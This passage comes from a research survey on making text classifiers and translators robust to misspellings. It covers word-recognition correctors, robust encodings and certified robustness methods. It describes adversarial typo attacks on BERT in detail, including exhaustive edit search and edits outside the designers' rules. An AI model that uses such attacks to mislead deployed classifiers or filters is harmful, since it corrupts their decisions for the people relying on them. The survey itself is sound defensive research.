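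*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which builds on H-Net, likewise found that character noise sharply reduced the accuracy of a subword Llama 3.2 model but harmed byte models less.

More training data can have a similar effect. BLT averaged 64.3% over five kinds of noise, compared with 56.9% for the Llama 3 model trained on the same data. Llama 3.1, a subword model of the same size with 16 times as much training data, also averaged 64.3%, and was less than a point behind BLT on text with deleted letters. Developers who already train on that much text may therefore gain less robustness to typos from giving up subwords. According to Sperduti and Moreo, researchers have proposed few new methods against misspellings since LLMs appeared, probably because experiments with such large models are expensive.

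## Correcting words before a classifier or translator reads them

Noisy training and character input both change the model. Another option is to correct the text first, using a separate program that guesses the intended words and passes them to the unchanged model. One such program can serve many models, including commercial ones that users can't retrain, and developers can train it on ordinary text without labels or translations. But when it guesses wrong, the model receives the wrong word as if the writer had typed it. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested this defence against an attacker who looks for the most damaging typo in each sentence.

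### An attack that tries every edit

The attacker can swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, the attacker may change only the inner letters of a word. The attacker may not change very common words or words of fewer than four letters.

For a single edit, the program tries every permitted change until one makes the classifier give the wrong answer, so the resulting accuracy is the true worst case for one edit of this kind. For two edits, it keeps the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer, then tries every change to the remaining words. This can miss the most harmful pair, so the true worst-case accuracy for two edits may be lower than the measured one.

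Pruthi and colleagues attacked four models that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One was BERT, and the other three were LSTMs that differed in their input. The table gives accuracy in percent when the attacker could use all four kinds of edit.

| Model | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
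| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| BERT, subwords | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

With one edit per sentence, BERT did worse than guessing, which would score about 50%. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" in a review that called a film "relentless and beautiful" switched its classification to unfavourable. The edits rarely changed what a person would understand. In a check of 50 reviews that the attack had caused a model to misclassify, 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

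In *Adv-BERT*, one typo chosen using gradients lowered BERT's accuracy on similar data only to 69.0%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a faster search can miss typos that do much more damage.

### Why subword and character models were easier to attack

A model that reads pieces of words or single letters can still use the undamaged part of a misspelled word, but it also gives this attacker more options than a model that reads whole words does, and it did worse as a result.

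An attacker can make six swaps, seven deletions and about 200 additions among the seven inner letters of "beautiful". A word model maps nearly all of these misspellings to the same unknown symbol, so the attacker can do little more than hide the word. With a character or subword model, nearly every misspelling is a different input, and the attacker can choose the one that misleads the model most.

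The results for each kind of edit fit this explanation. Swaps, which offer few options, lowered BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, while additions lowered it to 46.2%. BERT differs from the word model in many ways besides its input, but the word and character LSTMs share a basic design, and one edit lowered their accuracy by 21 and 38 points respectively. Heigold and colleagues had found that character input reduces the harm from random typos in translation, so it can help with random errors even if it makes a model more vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones.

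### Training on typos hardly helped

Pruthi and colleagues first tried two standard defences on BERT. In one, random augmentation, they doubled the training set by adding examples with one random typo each. This lowered accuracy under the one-edit attack from 45.8% to 41.0%, and under the two-edit attack from 24.6% to 15.8%.

Adversarial training repeatedly added misspelled examples that fooled the current model to the training set, until the model's accuracy under attack stopped improving on separate test data. The final model scored 47.0% with one edit and 20.2% with two. It improved most against neighbouring-key errors, from 54.3% to 60.1%.

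Both models had learned their training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled new words. They therefore showed no gain like the one Karpukhin and colleagues achieved against natural errors by training on random ones.

### A network that ignores the order of inner letters

The defence that worked better builds on a network that Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. They took the idea from the finding that people can read words with jumbled inner letters. The network represents the nth word of a sentence by three vectors joined together:

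$$x_n = \begin{bmatrix} b_n \\ i_n \\ e_n \end{bmatrix}.$$

b_n marks the first letter, e_n marks the last, and i_n counts the letters in between without recording their order. For "University", b_n marks "U", e_n marks "y", and i_n records two i's and one each of n, v, e, r, s and t. "Uinervtisy" has the same representation. If the alphabet has N characters, the whole vector has 3N entries.

An LSTM reads these vectors in order and chooses a correctly spelled word for each position from a fixed vocabulary. "Form" and "from" have the same vector, so the LSTM has to use the context to choose between them. Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar also ignores letter order, but it does so for the first and last letters too, so more words share a vector.

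Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the network with a charCNN trained on the same text and with the spell checker Enchant. They put one error into every word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place. The table gives the percentage of words that each system restored.

| System | Jumbled letters | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 17.2 | 21.3 | 35.0 |
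| Enchant | 57.2 | 37.0 | 88.5 |
| Semi-character network | 99.0 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because jumbling the inner letters doesn't change the network's input. The network only has to learn one vector for each word and tell anagrams apart. A version with 50 hidden units instead of 650 did almost as well, at 98.5%. Apart from capitalization errors, most of its mistakes were anagrams, such as "three" for "there" and "trial" for "trail".

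Deletions are harder because they remove information. "Place" without its "l" is another word, "pace", and "mss" could stand for "mess", "mass" or "miss".

The researchers also built versions that ignored the position of the last letter, the first letter or all letters. Accuracy on jumbled words fell to 98.7%, 98.1% and 96.8%, respectively. Rayner and colleagues had found that jumbled beginnings also slow human readers more than jumbled endings do. Sakaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network reproduces part of human reading. The differences are small, though, and could also arise simply because first letters distinguish English words better than last letters do.

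### Three ways to handle an unknown word

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested their network only on words in its vocabulary of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a network with a vocabulary of just a few words could score 100% on such a test. An attacker can exploit the words outside the network's vocabulary.

They trained their own version on film reviews, with one of the four edits in each word, and had it predict the original words. It too had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and about 5% of the words in the test reviews had never occurred in its training text. When the network's best guess is "unknown word", the program needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

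- Pass-through leaves the word as it was typed.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word that is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second network, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

If the first network doesn't recognise "dwnbeat", pass-through gives the classifier "dwnbeat" and the neutral fallback gives it "a". The background fallback gives it "downbeat" if the second network predicts the word correctly.

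The next table gives the percentage of words that were wrong after correction. Before correction, nearly every word of four or more letters contained an error. After the Deadline was the best free spell checker that Pruthi and colleagues found.

| Corrector | Swap | Drop | Add | Neighbouring key | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Deadline | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Background network alone | 6.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
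| Pass-through | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Neutral word | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Background fallback | 5.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

The background fallback, which uses the small network for common words and the large background network for the rest, made about a third fewer errors than pass-through. It also did better than the background network alone, which has many more words to confuse and was trained on text with different word frequencies.

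### How much accuracy the defence restored

Pruthi and colleagues then let the attacker search for typos that would fool the corrector and BERT together. The table compares all the defences.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
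| Pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background fallback | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Every corrector did far better than either kind of training. Even the ordinary spell checker raised accuracy under the one-edit attack by 21 points. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that correctors learn more about typos because their training target is the correct word. A classifier trained on misspelled reviews receives only a label for the whole review. Other researchers had also used spell checkers to protect classifiers, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021).

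With the neutral fallback, BERT scored 88.3% whether the text had no swaps, one or two, because swapping inner letters doesn't change the recognizer's input. Accuracy fell to 81.1% with one deletion, 78.8% with one neighbouring-key error and 78.0% with one addition. The spell checker did slightly better on neighbouring-key errors, at 80.0%.

### Sensitivity

The neutral fallback protected BERT best, even though it made about 50% more word errors than the background fallback. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues defined sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs to the classifier an attacker can still produce after the recognizer has processed the text.

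Let s′₁, …, s′ₙ be all the versions of a sentence s that an attack of type A can produce. Let W be the word recognizer, and let V turn W's output into the downstream model's input. If #ᵤ counts the distinct items in a list, sensitivity is

$$S^A_{W,V} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\ldots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

Suppose that the attacker may drop one inner letter from "beautiful", which gives seven misspellings. The recognizer restores four of them and answers "unknown" for the other three. What happens next depends on the fallback:

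- With the neutral word, the classifier can receive only "beautiful" or "a". The sensitivity is 2/7, or 29%.
- With pass-through, BERT can receive "beautiful" or any of the three misspellings, which makes 4/7, or 57%. A word model treats all three as the same unknown symbol, so its sensitivity is 2/7.
- With the background fallback, the second network might restore one of the three and turn the others into "bountiful" and "bashful". Both kinds of classifier then have three possible inputs, which makes 3/7, or 43%.

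The measured values follow the same pattern. The next table gives error rates for mixed errors and accuracy under the one-edit attack. All figures are percentages.

| Fallback | Words wrong | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Sensitivity, word model | Accuracy, word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |
| Background | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 59.6 |
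| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |

The problem is clearest in the word model, where the background fallback gave the most accurate recognizer but the least protection, only one point more than no defence. The fallback turned some misspellings into real words with the wrong meaning, and the attacker could choose among them, whereas without it the attacker could mostly only hide words.

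Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity usually matters more than the error rate, as long as the error rate is reasonably low. The evidence comes from only three fallbacks, and for BERT the neutral word beat the background fallback by two points with one edit and half a point with two. Low sensitivity is also useless by itself, because a recognizer that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest sensitivity possible but remove all the information the classifier needs.

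Sensitivity values for different kinds of edit aren't comparable either. The neutral version gives the same output whichever inner letters the attacker swaps, yet its sensitivity is 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for additions. A word has only a few possible swaps, so even a single output is a large share of that number.

### What the neutral word costs

Replacing unknown words with "a" does little harm in film reviews, where the informative words are mostly common. Paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, depends more on rare words such as names. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the recognizers for this task and tested BERT on 200 sentence pairs.

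| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text by five points because the recognizer replaced some correctly spelled names. But it scored one point higher than pass-through under the two-edit attack, a difference of two sentence pairs. Pass-through is the better choice for this task, even though it lets an attacker produce more distinct inputs.

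### Attackers with more freedom

Two typos per sentence is a strict limit, so in *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allowed one in every word, still without changes to first and last letters. By their count, an average film review has about 5 million versions if an attacker may edit up to two words, and about 10⁹⁷ if every word may contain a typo. No program can try 10⁹⁷ versions, so they used a beam search that explored a tiny fraction of them.

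They attacked BERT on six classification tasks, with and without a recognizer that used the neutral fallback. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | Typos in any word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| Random augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Recognizer with neutral word | 78.2 | 35.3 |

The recognizer was again the best of the three, but under attack it got almost two-thirds of the examples wrong, and a more thorough search would probably have lowered its score further. On film reviews alone it scored 53.2%, compared with 68.0% in Pruthi and colleagues' test with two edits. Jones and colleagues instead proposed a defence that gives many misspellings the same code, which makes it possible to calculate the true worst case.

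The recognizer also lowered accuracy on clean text by eight points on average, and the losses were not limited to paraphrase detection. The largest was in a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 54.9%, not far above guessing.

The limits on the attacker matter as much as the number of typos. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) retested the recognizer in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* and found that it gives useful protection only while the attacker follows the original rules. Those rules make sense if every word must stay readable. But a review can keep its overall meaning when one word is unreadable, and real attackers have no reason to follow rules that suit the defence.

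A recognizer may also fail on kinds of error absent from its training data. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer on Eger and Benz's collection of errors, which includes phonetic spellings, look-alike characters and missing spaces. The recognizer and a standard spell checker both did poorly.

Their own corrector needs no training on misspellings. It works in three steps:

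1. It measures how many edits separate each typed word from every entry in BERT's vocabulary and converts the distances into probabilities. It also considers different ways of dividing the text, so that "Aman isdriving" can become "A man is driving".
2. It hides one position at a time and has BERT predict which words fit the context. It multiplies the two sets of probabilities, so that a likely word has to resemble the typed one and also suit the sentence. It then uses the improved guesses as context for the next position.
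3. If several ways of dividing the text remain, it uses GPT, a language model, to help choose the most plausible sentence.

The second step assumes that a typo depends only on the word and not on its context:

$$P(w \mid \text{typed word, context}) \propto P(w \mid \text{typed word})\; P(w \mid \text{context}).$$

Keller and colleagues report that this method restored sentences about as well as paid online workers who had seen three examples, and sometimes better. They measured only how well it restored the text, so the result doesn't show how much the method would protect a classifier.

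### Correctors that make better use of context

The right correction often depends on the rest of the sentence. "Thaught" should become "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" but "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship". These examples come from *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020), which compared ten English correctors. Its main test contained nearly 70,000 real spelling mistakes from learners' writing, with 6.8% of all tokens misspelled.

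The widely used checker Aspell, which ignores context, corrected 48.7% of the mistakes. JamSpell, which considers sequences of three words, corrected 68.9%. A semi-character network corrected 76.7%, and adding word vectors from the language model ELMo raised this to 79.8%.

The kind of error in the training text mattered more than the ELMo vectors did. A semi-character network trained on random letter changes corrected 64.2% of the real mistakes. It corrected 76.0% when the training errors came from lists of real misspellings and from letter confusions in search-engine logs. Random typos therefore prepare a corrector imperfectly for human ones, as they do a translator trained on noisy text.

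A high correction rate doesn't guarantee a cleaner text, because correctors also change words that were right. After correction by the best network, 3.5% of all words were wrong. Mistakes it had failed to correct made up only 1.4 percentage points of this, so it must have introduced errors into about two correct words in every hundred. JamSpell left more mistakes uncorrected but introduced only about 0.7 errors per hundred words, and its output had fewer wrong words overall (2.8%).

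Jayanthi and colleagues also tested the ELMo version against Pruthi and colleagues' attack on sentiment classifiers. It protected the word model slightly better than the earlier pass-through recognizer, with 64.0% accuracy against 63.2% for one edit and 58.0% against 52.4% for two. It made almost no difference for the character model, where the older recognizer with the neutral word did clearly better, with 55.2% and 48.4% against 51.5% and 41.0%. The new corrector passes unknown words through unchanged, so this result agrees with the argument about sensitivity, since limiting the attacker's options protected the character model more than better use of context did.

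### Spell checking before translation

Translation requires more from a corrector than sentiment classification does. If the corrector falls back on a neutral word and replaces a name with "a", the name disappears from the translation. This fallback is therefore of little use for translation, and the corrector has to find the right word or leave the text alone.

Belinkov and Bisk's experiment with Google's spell checker shows how difficult it was in 2018 to correct text before translation. They accepted the checker's first suggestion for every mistake it found, then ran the text through Google Translate. These are the BLEU scores.

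| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell checking recovered about 18% of the lost translation quality in French and 32% in German, but it made the Czech translations slightly worse. According to Belinkov and Bisk, the checker often had only one suggestion for a French or German mistake. For Czech it often gave a long list of inflected forms, and choosing the right one would probably require a detailed model of the grammar. A checker can also easily miss the many French mistakes that are themselves real words.

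Correcting grammar as well as spelling can help with learners' writing. Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, found that grammatical errors in English sentences lowered a translation system's score by 3.1 BLEU points. Training the system on artificial grammatical errors and running an automatic grammar corrector before translation together recovered 1.9 of those points.

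### Correction and newer translation systems

Peters and Martins tested two correctors on English sentences with synthetic typos. One was JamSpell, which processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other was a 1.2-billion-parameter mT5 model, which they trained on the misspellings from NeuSpell. The mT5 model processes the whole sentence and can output any word, but it is much slower than JamSpell and sometimes generates text with no basis in the input.

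They first measured how closely the corrected sentences matched the originals when every word contained an error. The scores are chrF.

| Kind of error | Uncorrected | Corrected by JamSpell | Corrected by mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Dropped letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

Dropped letters were again the hardest to repair, as they had been for Sakaguchi and colleagues' network.

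The benefit of correction depended on the translator. In English-to-French translation, correcting the text with mT5 raised the COMET score of OPUS, the small conventional system, by more than 40 points when at least half of the words contained errors. NLLB and Tower gained less. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction, probably because it can usually work out the intended word from the typo and its context. If the corrector guesses wrong, GPT-3.5 receives a correctly spelled but wrong word and no longer has the original spelling to work from.

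The gain for OPUS also requires running mT5, which is about five times the size of the English–French OPUS model. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters handles typos far better than OPUS and needs no corrector. Anyone who can run a model of that size may find it simpler to replace the translator than to put a corrector in front of it.

Correcting clean sentences did little damage, lowering COMET scores by at most 0.11 points with mT5 and by less than half a point with JamSpell. A developer who expects occasional bursts of heavy typing errors could therefore leave a corrector on, at least for well-edited text.

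### Why correction failed on Reddit comments

Reddit comments gave a different result. These are the COMET scores for English to French on MTNT.

| Source text | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| Corrected by JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| Corrected by mT5 | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |

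Both correctors lowered every system's score by more than a point, even for OPUS, which had gained so much from correction on synthetic typos. Peters and Martins suggest that the comments contain too few spelling errors for the benefit of fixing them to outweigh the corrector's own mistakes.

About 2.2% of the English tokens in MTNT are misspelled. If JamSpell worked as well on Reddit as it does on learners' writing in NeuSpell's figures, it would repair about 1.5 words in every hundred and spoil 0.7, which should help OPUS slightly. Since it hurt OPUS instead, it probably spoils many more words on Reddit, where names and slang can look like mistakes. The correctors were trained on other kinds of text.

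Results for individual sentences support this. With Tower as the translator, JamSpell improved 9.4% of the translations and worsened 23.8%, while mT5 improved 29.2% and worsened 34.5%.

The last row of the table shows the score from always choosing the best of the three translations of each comment. This score is about one point higher than the score for uncorrected text. It is an upper limit that can't be reached in practice, because choosing perfectly requires the reference translation. OPUS and NLLB still scored higher than this limit after fine-tuning on MTNT.

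A translation model may make fewer mistakes on noisy text if it also learns to correct errors in the source. Li, Rei and Specia (2021), in *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness*, added error correction as a training task. They report better translations of noisy text into French and German, with no loss of quality on clean text.

Correction also assumes that each word has one standard form to restore. Sperduti and Moreo object that this is often untrue, since "labor" and "labour" are both correct and a system should handle either. A corrector may also remove spellings that matter for translation. If a character in a novel speaks in dialect, a good translation might use a comparable dialect in the target language, but standardising the text first removes the signs that the character speaks differently.

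## Encodings that give many misspellings the same input

A word recognizer has to predict which word the writer meant, and an attacker can look for typos that make it predict the wrong one. Jones and colleagues avoid this step with robust encodings, which replace each word with a code from a fixed table before the text reaches the classifier. Similar words share a code, so most misspellings of a word receive the same code as the word itself and don't change the classifier's input. The classifier trains on codes instead of words and needs no misspelled examples.

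If α is the encoding and g the classifier, the whole system computes f(s) = g(α(s)). Each word wᵢ gets its code π(wᵢ) without regard to its neighbours:

$$\alpha(s) = [\pi(w_1), \pi(w_2), \ldots, \pi(w_L)].$$

The attacker may edit each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two adjacent letters. The first and last letters of the word must stay the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions.

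### Stability and fidelity

A useful encoding needs both stability and fidelity. Stability means that the typos of a word map to few different codes. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can still tell sentences apart. An encoding that gave every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, because it would have no fidelity. Giving every string its own code would preserve all the information but would not protect against typos.

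The two aims conflict because words share typos. The typo "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. The table can assign only one code to "aut", so "at" and "aunt" can both be fully stable only if they share that code.

Jones and colleagues took 100,000 common English words and linked any two that can turn into the same typo. Their simpler encoding, connected components, gives one code to all words joined by a chain of links. This makes the vocabulary as stable as possible, but it also merges words that have no typo in common. For example, "at" and "about" get the same code because "abet" shares the typo "aet" with "at" and the typo "abot" with "about".

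The other encoding, agglomerative clustering, allows some instability in return for keeping common words apart. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves a weighted score, stopping when no merger helps. The score is

$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab},$$

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|, \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_w \rVert^2.$$

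Here ρ(w) is the word's relative frequency, and B(w) is the set of codes assigned to the word and its typos. The vector v_w has a 1 in the word's own place and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors in the word's cluster. Merging a rare word with a common one reduces fidelity only slightly, and much less than merging two common words, because the average stays close to the common word's vector.

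A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent of those words. A string that is neither a vocabulary word nor a typo of one becomes a blank.

### A four-word example

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "at", "about", "aunt" and "abet", with invented frequencies of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%. The table compares three ways to group these words, using γ = 0.3, the value in the main experiments. Lower numbers are better.

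| Clusters | Average number of reachable codes | Loss of fidelity | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four words separate | 1.07 | 0 | 0.749 |
| "at", "aunt" and "abet" together | 1.01 | 0.094 | 0.735 |
| All four words together | 1.00 | 0.446 | 0.834 |

When each word has its own code, typos of "abet" can receive any of the four codes, but the word is so rare that this hardly affects the average. The procedure first merges "at" with "aunt", then adds "abet" to that group. It stops there because merging "at" with "about" would reduce fidelity too much. "Abet" remains slightly unstable because its typo "abot" receives the code for "about".

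When the classifier is BERT, the code is the most common word in the cluster. In this example, BERT would receive "at" wherever the writer typed "at", "aunt" or "abet". Using real words as codes lets BERT benefit from its pretraining.

### Computing the true worst case

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but with a stable encoding a program can find the true value by checking every case. If B(s) contains all the code sequences that permitted typos in sentence s can produce, then

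$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\;\min_{z \in B(s)}\; q(g(z), y).$$

The attacker chooses the typo in each word independently, so B(s) contains every combination of the codes that the individual words can reach. If one word can reach two codes, another three, and the rest one each, six runs of the classifier cover every possible misspelling of the sentence.

With the agglomerative encoding, an average of 46% of test items had only one reachable sequence, so no permitted typo could affect them. With connected components, the average was 62%. Jones and colleagues did not check the 0.009% of test items with more than 10,000 reachable sequences and counted the answers as wrong.

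### Results on six tasks

They tested the encodings on six classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They built each encoding once and used it for all six. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and its first two rows repeat the earlier results for BERT alone and BERT with the recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues.

| System | No attack | Search for typos | True worst case |
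|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT with recognizer | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| BERT with connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The usual comparison is 71.3% for the encoding against 35.3% for the recognizer. These numbers measure different things, but a better search could only lower the recognizer's score, so the true gap is at least 36 points. The search also missed some harmful typos in the encoded systems and so overestimated their worst-case accuracy by 0.6 and 2.1 points.

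On film reviews, the agglomerative encoding kept 80.7% accuracy with a typo allowed in every word. Pruthi and colleagues' best defence had scored 75.0% with one typo per review.

Encoding text this way lowered accuracy on clean text by ten points on average. The loss ranged from four points for detecting paraphrases in news text to more than 15 on MNLI, a large test of natural language inference. On the smallest inference test, worst-case accuracy was 49.8%, which is no better than guessing.

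The two aims conflict. When Jones and colleagues changed γ to give more weight to fidelity, accuracy on clean film reviews rose, but the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy widened. Worst-case accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of γ.

### Scrambled words are easier to encode

The method works better when the attacker can only rearrange a word's inner letters. An encoding built to resist this attack gave BERT an average accuracy of 81.4% with or without scrambling. Without the encoding, scrambles chosen to cause errors lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

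The likely reason is that scrambling creates no chains like the one from "at" to "about". Two words can turn into the same scramble only if they have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, and few pairs of English words do.

Sperduti and Moreo tested how much worse a model performs if it never learns the order of a word's inner letters. They trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text, one with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, and one with all the letters in alphabetical order. After 500,000 training steps, the model trained on normal text averaged 0.712 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 0.675 for sorted inner letters and 0.694 for fully sorted words. After two million steps, the model trained on sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the one trained on fully sorted words stayed at 0.694.

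This suggests that sorting the inner letters mostly makes text slower to learn from, although the model trained on normal text didn't get the extra training. The loss was greatest in judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the normal model scored 0.195 and the model trained on sorted inner letters never exceeded 0.165.

### Edits outside the rules

The guarantee covers only the edits the designers had in mind. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT with the agglomerative encoding on film reviews, first under the original rules and then with one rule removed at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications that the attack overturned.

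| Rule removed | Robust encoding | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 70.34 |
| Leave short words alone | 0.96 | 74.61 |
| Edit each word only once | 5.46 | 74.09 |
| Keep the last letter | 71.72 | 93.91 |
| Keep the first letter | 88.93 | 98.58 |
| Use only lowercase letters | 98.09 | 99.22 |

The attack almost always failed when it was limited to the edits the encoding was designed for, but it succeeded nearly every time once it could use characters other than lowercase letters. For example, an attacker who can insert a space can split a word into two strings that the table was not designed to handle. Ordinary typists also insert spaces by mistake, and they mistype first and last letters.

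Permitting more edits would require a new table. It would also link more words, so the clusters would grow and fidelity would fall.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising. When they trained BERT on edits found by their own attack, the success rate of one-character attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Pruthi and colleagues had gained almost nothing from adversarial training, but they used a different attack and training procedure. The newer result was measured against only one attack and does not guarantee robustness against a better one.

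### Why translation is harder

Jones and colleagues tested only classification. In principle, the exact check would also work for translation, because a program could translate every reachable code sequence and take the lowest score. But translation depends more on the distinctions that the encoding removes. If "aunt" and "at" share a code, a classifier can usually still judge a film review from its other words, but a translation model would have to work out from the context which word the writer meant, even when the source has no typos. Names and rare words outside the vocabulary would disappear.

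Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar, which gives anagrams the same representation, shows that merging words can reduce translation quality even on clean text. An encoding that merged only words with the same inner letters would reduce it less, but would not protect against missing or wrong letters.

### Proving robustness without a table of codes

Without first reducing the input to codes, other researchers have tried to prove that a classifier's answer can't change. Their methods usually can't compute worst-case accuracy exactly, so they give a lower limit, called certified accuracy, while an attack gives an upper limit.

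An early example is Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They considered an attacker who replaces up to a set number of characters with neighbouring keys. Their method works as follows:

1. It runs every version of the text with one replacement through the first layer of the network.
2. It records the lowest and highest value that each unit in that layer can take, with the changes scaled up to cover several replacements.
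3. It calculates the resulting range for each unit in the later layers.
4. It certifies the answer if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

The ranges include combinations of values that no real typo could produce, so the method may fail to certify a safe answer. Huang and colleagues included the worst possible scores in the training objective to keep the ranges narrow. According to Jones and colleagues, this approach certified 74.9% accuracy on film reviews against three replacements but did not cover insertions or deletions. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents a method that lets users define the permitted edits, including insertions, deletions and swaps. It trains models by searching for harmful examples of some edits and calculating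 ranges for the others.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed LipsLev, which covers any insertion, deletion or replacement of a character, including spaces and first letters. It limits how much a single edit can change the network's scores. Let m(s) be the right class's lead over its closest rival, and let G be the most that one edit can change any such lead. The answer is then safe for at least

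$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{m(s)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits. If the lead is 2.5 and each edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can overturn the answer. During training, LipsLev scales each layer so that G is at most 1. Certifying an answer then takes only one run of the network.

The next table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack and, for one edit, with the exact result from trying every possible edit. AG-News tests sorting news by topic, and SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews. All figures are percentages.

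| Test | No edits | One edit, attack | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

For one edit, the attack result was very close to the true worst case, while the certified figure was far below it. For two edits, there were too many possibilities to try, so the true figure could be anywhere between the attack result and the certified one.

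The networks are also small and not very accurate. LipsLev doesn't work with transformers, partly because their outputs can change without limit and partly because LipsLev can't account for the tokenizer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods that limit a network's sensitivity, describes LipsLev in its section on certified language models.

 The review also describes a variant of edit distance for text that a tokenizer has already split.

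### Certificates for large models

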